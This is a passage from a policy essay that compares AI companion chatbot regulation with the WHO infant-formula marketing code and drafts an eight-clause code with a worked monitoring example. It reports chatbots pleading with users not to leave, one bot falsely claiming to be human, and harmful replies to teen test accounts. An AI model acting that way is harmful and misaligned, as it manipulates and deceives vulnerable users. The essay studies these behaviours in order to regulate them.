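Critics of the new laws argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes this case while urging companies to take deaths linked to chatbots extremely seriously. A related argument is that users have a right to receive information, so a law that restricts a chatbot's replies also restricts the people who read them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a critic who warns that, without this protection, a government could dictate what chatbots tell people about gender or marriage. She cites a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

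The America First Policy Institute argues that if a government may restrict a product or service in the physical world, it may restrict the digital equivalent. This argument works well for sexually explicit material, which states can already keep from children, but less well for opinions and compliments, because no state could forbid a shop assistant from offering them to a teenager.

The best-known ruling comes from the lawsuit over the Florida teenager's death. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She was not prepared to treat the AI model's output as speech at that stage, and she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive it. Her ruling was more cautious than Mintz's description of it as the first to find that an AI model's output is not protected speech. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

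Courts have also ruled on related laws. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages. In November a federal appeals court considered Florida's limits on addictive social media features for minors. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the appeals court thought the law probably affected protected expression but was neutral about content, which makes a law easier to defend. Goldman, a critic of such laws, called the decision a "rough ruling for free speech".

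In September 2026 a judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The judge refused mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling reveals little about free speech. In November, Google, Meta and TikTok challenged a California law on addictive social media features, according to Smalley's *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids* (2026). If the three companies win, operators of AI companions will probably use the same arguments against Adam's Law.

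No court appears to have ruled yet on a companion statute itself. Time limits, memory settings and factual notices seem easiest to defend, because they do not depend on the views a chatbot expresses. New York's restriction on personal opinions seems much harder to defend.

### Age checks

A rule that applies only to minors requires companies to find out who is a minor, which usually means checking adults' ages too. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill defined minors by the operator's "actual knowledge" but required age checks for everyone. The signed version keeps both provisions. The council also warned that companies might withdraw educational tools, which would hurt students whose families cannot afford a tutor.

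*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that legislators are copying measures that failed for social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that different laws in each state would complicate compliance without protecting children much better.

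The privacy objection is serious for AI companions because people tell them things they would not want linked to their names. New York reduces this risk by requiring companies to delete age-check data immediately after use, with exceptions for other legal duties, and California does so by limiting its phone signal to an age bracket. Both measures still depend on companies handling the data properly. Parental controls avoid identity checks for most adults, but they protect only children whose parents set them up.

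### Self-regulation and outside checks

BBB National Programs, an American organization that runs industry self-regulation schemes, has started an AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative. Protzmann, who leads the initiative, advises companies to prepare for scrutiny of disclosure, crisis response, age checks and features that encourage dependence. Her account includes no standard that a chatbot must meet and no penalty for failing.

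The International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code is more developed. Its 2024 edition makes companies responsible for their marketing even when AI generates it, and requires advertising to be recognizable as advertising. National advertising bodies apply the code and hear complaints, so someone other than the advertiser decides whether an advertisement complies. But the code covers all advertising and has no rules specific to emotional relationships with a product.

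AI companies have also adopted voluntary policies. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisements would be labeled, kept separate from answers and not shown to users it believed were under 18. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. No outside body can enforce these policies, though if a company broke one, a government could sue it for deceiving consumers.

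Campaign groups have begun to test such promises. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm created four ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and linked each to a parent's account. Researchers used each account to ask 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that they judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. When a first answer was safe, they kept pressing for up to 20 more minutes, and the total rose to 98.

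OpenAI's system is supposed to alert parents to signs of serious danger, but it sent alerts only to the British and Irish parent accounts, not to the American or Canadian ones. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, and few teenagers would press as hard as the researchers did. OpenAI objected that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products. Still, a parent who receives no alert cannot tell whether the child is safe or the system has missed something, and only OpenAI has the records that would show which.

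A company's promises may also lapse if the company fails. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The leading bidder offered $10 million for its app and its users' conversations, on condition that a court allow the conversations to be transferred without asking users for permission again.

### Advertising claims, adults and borders

Most American rules on what a chatbot may do protect only minors. After an age check, a New York operator can give a 19-year-old a companion that flatters, claims to feel emotions and begs its user to stay. Most adult users of companion apps are about that age, and the state companion laws give them little beyond notices and crisis referrals. The EU's ban on manipulation protects adult users only against significant harm.

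The companion laws also contain almost no rules on how companies advertise companions. California and New York forbid a chatbot to tell a child that it has feelings, but these provisions apply only to the chatbot's replies and would not stop a company from putting the slogan "AI that feels alive" on a billboard outside a school. Adam's Law regulates advertisements that children see inside a chatbot but does not cover advertisements for the chatbot itself.

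Such claims fall under general consumer law. The eight states suing OpenAI under this law also accuse the company of rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Consumer law can be used against false claims about safety, and it protects adults. But it is usually enforced after the advertising has run, and a court may find a slogan such as "always on your side" too vague to be false.

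The state laws also do little about promotion from abroad. New York's law applies when the user is physically in the state, wherever the operator is. This provision covers foreign apps but leaves open how the attorney general would collect a fine from a small developer with no American office. Neither New York's law nor Adam's Law requires app stores to remove a companion that breaks the rules, or social networks to stop advertising it.

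## What the Code's record suggests for a code on AI companions

A marketing code could fill some of the gaps in the laws on AI companions, especially on advertising. How much it should borrow from the 1981 Code depends on how similar the case of AI companions is to that of breast-milk substitutes.

### Sikkink's conditions in 2026

Sikkink attributed the agreement of 1981 to shared knowledge, effective campaigners, companies open to pressure, short negotiations and a sympathetic host organization.

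Shared knowledge about AI companions is only partial. By 1980 even formula manufacturers accepted that breastfeeding was best. AI companies accept that a chatbot should not encourage suicide, but they do not accept that companions damage human relationships, and research has not settled whether they do. Fraser and colleagues treat the known deaths as warnings of how serious harm can happen, but do not think these cases establish that companions cause such harm in general.

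Campaigners have done well in national politics. Parents of teenagers who died, and their lawyers, contributed to the first laws in New York and California. But they do not appear to have an international network like IBFAN that could compare a company's conduct across countries.

The largest companies are probably as open to pressure as Nestlé was, because they sell many other products to the public. Character.AI closed open-ended chats to minors about a year after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. A boycott would hardly affect the hundreds of little-known small developers, but they matter less than their number suggests because a few apps take most of the revenue.

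Australia, California and New York all introduced enforceable rules for AI companions between August and November 2025, but international negotiations do not appear to have begun, and no organization has offered to host them. WHO would be the obvious choice if its member states regarded companionship as a health matter. In the Brookings policy brief *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), the law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that they should, citing an estimate by the US Surgeon General's office that a lack of social connection raises the risk of early death by 26%.

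These conditions favor a narrow code. Negotiators could probably agree now that a chatbot should not beg a child to keep chatting or to pay. They are much further from agreeing that human company is better than an AI companion, the equivalent of the Code's starting point. In this respect AI companions are more like medicines than formula, and Sikkink expected precise codes to be harder to achieve for medicines.

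### Differences between formula and companions

Formula makers relied on nurses, posters and samples to persuade mothers. An AI companion can persuade users directly, through replies it composes for each one, and a code that covered only advertisements would miss most of that persuasion. The WHO Code gives some support for covering the replies too, since its definition of marketing includes "information services" as well as advertising and selling. But a rule on a chatbot's replies partly regulates the product itself, and in the United States it raises harder free-speech questions than a ban on samples would.

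It is also harder to say what an AI companion displaces. Breast milk is a single substance, and researchers can record whether a baby receives it. They have no comparable measure of human company, and some users have little of it to begin with. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. The survey does not show whether AI caused this preference.

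Bernstein fears that AI companions deprive adolescents of the quarrels and embarrassments that teach them to get on with others. That is plausible, but one of her main statistics does not support it. The time Americans aged 15 to 24 spent with friends fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 minutes in 2024, and companion apps are too new to have caused much of that fall.

The harms of AI companions are also less settled than those of formula. Researchers eventually estimated how many deaths formula caused, but nobody has made a comparable estimate for companions. According to OpenAI, about 0.15% of interactions on its platform involve suicidal thoughts or intentions, which Fraser and colleagues convert into more than a million conversations a week. This figure measures how often people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not whether they are safer or less safe afterwards.

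The Code protects infants from the results of choices others make for them. Most users of companion apps are adults who choose for themselves, and many report benefits. This weakens the case for restricting what adults may use, though they still have an interest in companies not deceiving or pressuring them.

AI companions are harder to monitor than formula marketing because their conversations are private, whereas IBFAN's volunteers could photograph a poster in a clinic. In the Brookings panel discussion *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the health law scholar Sara Gerke pointed out that people use chatbots individually, so nobody else knows what happens in the conversations or how they affect behavior.

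A companion can also change overnight, whereas a formula label may stay the same for years. Bernstein notes that a product safe at launch may not be safe months later, because the system has changed or its maker has found a new way to earn money from it. Changes meant to protect users can also hurt them. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional, some users reported a sense of loss, and the company brought the intimate features back while strengthening its safeguards.

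The medical case for the Code therefore does not apply to AI companions. How companies responded to the Code is more useful. Formula companies moved their promotion to whatever the rules did not cover, and AI companies that earn money from engagement have a similar incentive.

### A draft code in eight clauses

The following clauses adapt the Code's articles and try to close gaps that formula companies used.

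> 1. This code covers any chatbot that at least 5% of regular users use for an ongoing personal relationship, whatever its maker calls it. The code binds makers, sellers and anyone they pay to promote the chatbot.

Articles 2 and 3 of the Code define most products by how companies market them. Companies responded by selling follow-up and toddler milks, and in Vietnam they registered formula as a "supplementary food". If a code on AI companions defined products by how people actually use them, companies would not gain an advantage by renaming them.

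Existing laws differ in which products they cover. Fraser and colleagues note that New York's first companion law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as research and technical help. California exempts only those "used only for" such purposes, so its law covers ChatGPT. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion laws by September 2026 and found that these laws differ significantly in the products they cover. China's rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exempt customer service, work, education and research tools.

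A monitor would survey a random sample of each popular chatbot's users. The 5% figure is arbitrary, but fixing it lets a company know in advance how it will be judged.

> 2. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot should accept it in its next reply. It should not plead, claim to be hurt, hint at something left unsaid, or ignore the goodbye. It should not start conversations the user has not asked for. It may offer help to a user who seems to be in danger.

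This clause adapts Article 5.5, which tells marketing staff not to seek contact with mothers. Formula companies avoided that restriction by setting up helplines, which mothers called themselves. Users of AI companions also make the first contact, so the clause covers what happens afterwards. It lists the forbidden replies because the Code never defined "idealize" and companies exploited the vagueness. The list includes the hint because it was the most effective reply in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The exception for danger is necessary because a suicidal person may also say goodbye. A monitor would test the clause with simulated goodbyes.

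> 3. Companies should not offer minors free trials, credits or gifts that lead to a paid companion, or reward them for time spent with a companion. If minors can use a companion for free, the company should not later charge them to keep the same character or its memories.

This clause adapts the ban on samples in Article 5 and the rule in Article 6.7 that supplies of donated formula should continue for as long as an infant needs them. Free formula could create a physical need and a free companion does not, but a child who has confided in a character for a month would lose something by refusing to pay. Free access itself is less of a concern, since charging for a companion would not make it safer for a child. A monitor would open accounts registered to 13-year-olds, keep them for three months, and record every offer and every feature that the company starts charging for.

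> 4. Companies should not claim or imply that a companion is human, has feelings, or equals human company. They should not claim that it relieves loneliness or treats a condition until a regulator has approved the evidence.

Under Article 7.2 of the Code, companies should not imply to health professionals that bottle feeding is equivalent or superior to breastfeeding. Article 9.2 rules out the word "humanized" on formula labels. Companies still sold "comfort" milks with claims about crying and sleep that no trial supported. A code on AI companions should therefore require sellers to prove their claims. A one-week trial of a companion would support a claim about the first week of use, but not a slogan about curing loneliness.

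A monitor would collect advertisements and app store listings, and also question the companions. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, shows how to record their answers. On 2 November 2026 she asked a Character.AI chatbot whether it was human, and it replied "Yes, I am". Five days later a chatbot on another service, Nastia, called itself "not quite human" but "very much alive". She kept dated screenshots, which matter because the company may change the chatbot before anyone hears the complaint.

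> 5. Companies should not give money, gifts or sponsored training to schools, teachers, clinicians or their associations. Schools and clinics may buy chatbots but should not accept them for free.

This clause draws on Articles 6 and 7. The Code's definition of a health care system already includes nurseries and child-care institutions, so adding schools is a modest step. The clause leaves out the Code's exceptions for disclosed sponsorship and donated supplies. Richter reports that in 1997, when Georgia had nearly finished drafting its law, Nestlé paid for doctors to visit Russia and gave two physicians "best doctor" awards. Helfer and colleagues report from WHO's figures that only 51 of 194 countries ban free or cheap formula throughout the health care system.

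Helfer and colleagues want a public database of formula companies' payments, like the one the US Sunshine Act created for medicine. A monitor could check a similar database for AI companies against conference programs and associations' accounts. Under the clause, some schools could not afford to buy what they now get free. Public money could pay for useful tools without giving the seller influence over the school.

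> 6. No employee's pay should depend on how long or how often people use a companion. Companies should not train or select models to increase that use.

Article 8.1 keeps formula sales out of marketing staff's bonuses and quotas. It covers only marketing staff because they did the persuading. At an AI company, engineers shape the persuasion, so the equivalent clause in an AI code would cover all staff. It would also cover training, because rewarding a model for long conversations creates much the same incentive as paying a milk nurse on commission. Compliance can't be checked from outside, so auditors would have to read the company's bonus plans, as they did at Reckitt's Malaysian business, and its model-training records.

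> 7. A company should not use a companion's name, characters or design on products that this code does not cover. A companion for adults should look and sound different from anything the company offers to minors.

This clause extends the advertising ban in Article 5.1 to cross-promotion, which formula companies used to get around it. An AI company could do the same by putting a companion's character in a homework tool or a game. A strict reading would be expensive for companies with one famous brand. OpenAI, for example, would need a new name for ChatGPT for Teens or for any adult companion it offered. A monitor could check whether two products are distinct enough by showing teenagers the advertisements and asking what each one is for, as Italian researchers did with pregnant women.

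> 8. Companies should give independent monitors a test account for every version of a companion, a dated record of changes, and a reply to each reported breach within thirty days. Companies should not choose or pay the monitors.

This clause gives monitors access and a right to an answer, both of which Article 11 left out. Its last sentence follows the Assembly's 1996 call for monitoring free of commercial influence, and it is stricter than Adam's Law, under which the operator chooses and pays its auditor. Monitors would not read real users' conversations. In addition to the test accounts the company knows about, they would secretly open some ordinary accounts to check whether the company treats the known ones better.

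### A worked example of monitoring

A monitor can check whether a companion app keeps to clause 2 by following the method of De Freitas and colleagues. She runs simulated conversations that each end in a goodbye, starting each one on a new account or in a fresh chat so that earlier conversations do not affect it. Two people then classify every reply separately. In the original audit, the two coders' agreement was at least 0.91 for every app, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

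The monitor ends 200 conversations, and 74 of the replies press the user to stay. The rate is

74 ÷ 200 = 0.37, or 37%

Another 200 conversations would give a slightly different number. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

The true rate under these test conditions is therefore probably between 30% and 44%. A company could not plausibly call such replies rare accidents.

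The margin is too small if the conversations are not independent. Suppose the monitor used only 20 characters, ten times each, and the correlation between replies from the same character was 0.2. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect, here 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 conversations would then count as about 71 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 11 points. The lower limit, 26%, would still be far too high to be an accident.

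Even if none of 200 replies pressed the user to stay, the true rate of such replies could be as high as about 1.5%.

A regulator could conclude from the 37% that the app regularly breaches clause 2, and could order the company to fix it. But the regulator could not conclude that the company intended the replies or that they harmed anyone. This evidence would not be enough by itself under the EU's ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm.

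The 37% applies only to conversations in which the user says goodbye, and many people leave without doing so. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If this app's users said goodbye at similar rates, between 4% and 9% of its conversations would contain a reply that pressed the user to stay, or roughly 43,000 to 86,000 replies a day on an app with a million daily conversations.

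After the company changes its model, the monitor repeats the test. If 20 of 200 replies now press the user to stay, the rate has fallen from 37% to 10%, a clear improvement of 27 points with a margin of error of 8 points. If 60 do, the rate has fallen by only 7 points with a margin of error of 9, so the change may have had no effect. Detecting small improvements would take far more than 200 conversations.

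### Recommendation, treaty, national law or app store terms

A recommendation by an international body is the quickest way for many countries to agree on a text, because no state has to ratify it. But 45 years after the Assembly adopted the Code as a recommendation, most states still lack strong laws based on it.

A treaty would bind the states that join it. Helfer and colleagues want one for formula because improper marketing is still widespread under the voluntary Code, and supporters of a code on companions could argue for skipping the voluntary stage. As with formula, a treaty would help most with cross-border advertising and in countries that fear a trade dispute. But it would take years to negotiate and be hard to amend, a serious drawback for a product that changes every month. The United States, where many of the largest companies are based, might not ratify it.

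National and state laws have produced nearly all the enforceable rules so far. China's final rules, issued in July 2026, keep the draft's two-hour reminder and require intervention when a user shows signs of dependency. According to Xinhua, three of the country's largest AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features, though Xinhua did not say the rules were the reason. Governments can also withdraw rules, as China did in 2017 when it removed from its regulations the parts of the formula Code it had adopted in the 1990s.

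App store terms could work fastest. Bernstein points out that Apple and Google distribute the vast majority of apps to American users, so removal from their stores would affect a developer in any country. She suggests using payment companies in the same way, as the United States did against online gambling. Australia's online safety code already relies on intermediaries. Platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, must offer a way to complain, report to the regulator, and require their customers to follow the code.

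However, app stores cannot remove a chatbot that people use through a website. Google runs one of the two stores and offers its own chatbot, Gemini, so it would be judging its competitors. And if the terms are only Google's and Apple's own policies, they can drop them whenever they like.

Governments should probably start with national laws that require app stores to remove companions that break the rules. An international recommendation would give governments that lack the staff to draft such a law a neutral text to work from, instead of a company's draft like the one Nestlé gave Russia. A treaty could come later, mainly to deal with advertising from abroad.

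### Approval before sale

Bernstein would regulate companions much as the United States regulates drugs and medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms and patterns of use, and a government agency could order a recall. She argues that a proposed ban on companions for minors amounts to a recall, because the product can return once its maker has made it safe. A recall would be easy, since a company can disable a feature remotely, as carmakers already do with software faults.

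Her best argument is that a company that makes its companion less addictive loses users to rivals that do not, so all companies need the same minimum standard. The history of infant formula supports her. When Nestlé agreed to cut back on free supplies in Peru, Wyeth stepped in with its own.

Bernstein also answers several objections. She does not regard refusal as final, because more than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that reapply eventually succeed. Some children would get round age limits, but the company would still have to exclude children by default. On free speech, she argues that the rules concern a product's design, and cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and YouTube liable for a child's addiction to social media. That verdict was about social media, though, and no higher court has decided how far the argument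 applies to a chatbot's words.

Proof is the harder problem, because there is no agreed test for whether a companion displaces friendships, whereas a drug trial can count deaths or measure blood pressure. The European Union faces the same difficulty with its KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. The Act would forbid companions and general chatbots that minors can use to simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The company would probably have replaced the model by the end of a year-long trial.

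Approval makes most sense for companions offered to children or as therapy, where the risks are greatest and a delay does the least harm. Approved companions would still need marketing rules, just as approved medicines need advertising rules.

### Lawsuits, self-regulation and leaving adults alone

Bernstein writes in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that lawsuits can force a company to disclose how it designed its product, and that the bad publicity worries investors, but that lawsuits are slow and often suffer setbacks. They also cost victims money and cause them distress, and a settlement sets no precedent. Fraser and colleagues would strengthen liability with a general duty of care, requiring companies to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. Such a duty could cover tactics nobody has thought of yet, which a list of eight clauses cannot.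 But Britain set out to create a broad duty for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules, and companies that follow them are protected from liability.

Self-regulation draws on the knowledge of the people who build the product. OpenAI, for example, moves users in severe distress to a less emotional model, which the first New York and California laws did not require. But a company can drop its own rules when users or investors object. Regulators could copy the best company rules into law, where they would also bind competitors.

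The case for leaving adults alone deserves more weight than it usually gets. Fraser and colleagues report that users typically know a companion is not a person, and that many value its reliability and lack of social risk. A therapist interviewed in TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* thinks banning companions could make loneliness worse. Adults may also enjoy things that would be unsuitable for a child, such as a possessive character in a romantic story.

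The draft clauses mostly respect this. Adults could still have companions with memory, affection and romance, and only clause 3 applies solely to minors. The rule on goodbyes makes it easier for adults to leave when they decide to. Clause 2 could include an exception for adults who ask for a character that protests. The company should leave this setting off by default and not encourage users to turn it on, or the exception would become another loophole.

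### Whether a code would delay the law

Critics of voluntary codes argue that companies accept them to avoid stricter rules. Richter quotes the ethicist Jane Pritchard, who warns that a code adopted to avoid legislation can leave the public worse off than no code, because it misleads people about managers' intentions.

The history of formula provides some evidence for this. Thailand relied on a voluntary code for 36 years and Australia for about three decades, although the Philippines replaced its voluntary code with a law after five years.

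Richter herself defends the Code of 1981, distinguishing codes that governments adopt as a guide for legislation from codes that depend on companies' goodwill. Without the Assembly's backing, she argues, it would have been harder for campaigners to demand national laws and for governments to get help from UN agencies. Her argument is hypothetical, but it fits the history of the Philippine law, which copied most of the Code.

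The risk of delay is smaller for companions because many laws already exist. A greater risk is that companies will use a weak international or federal code to argue against stronger state laws. To reduce this risk, the code should commit governments to replacing it with legislation by a deadline, such as three years. It should also describe itself as a minimum, just as the Assembly in 1981 called adoption of the formula Code and adherence to it "a minimum requirement".
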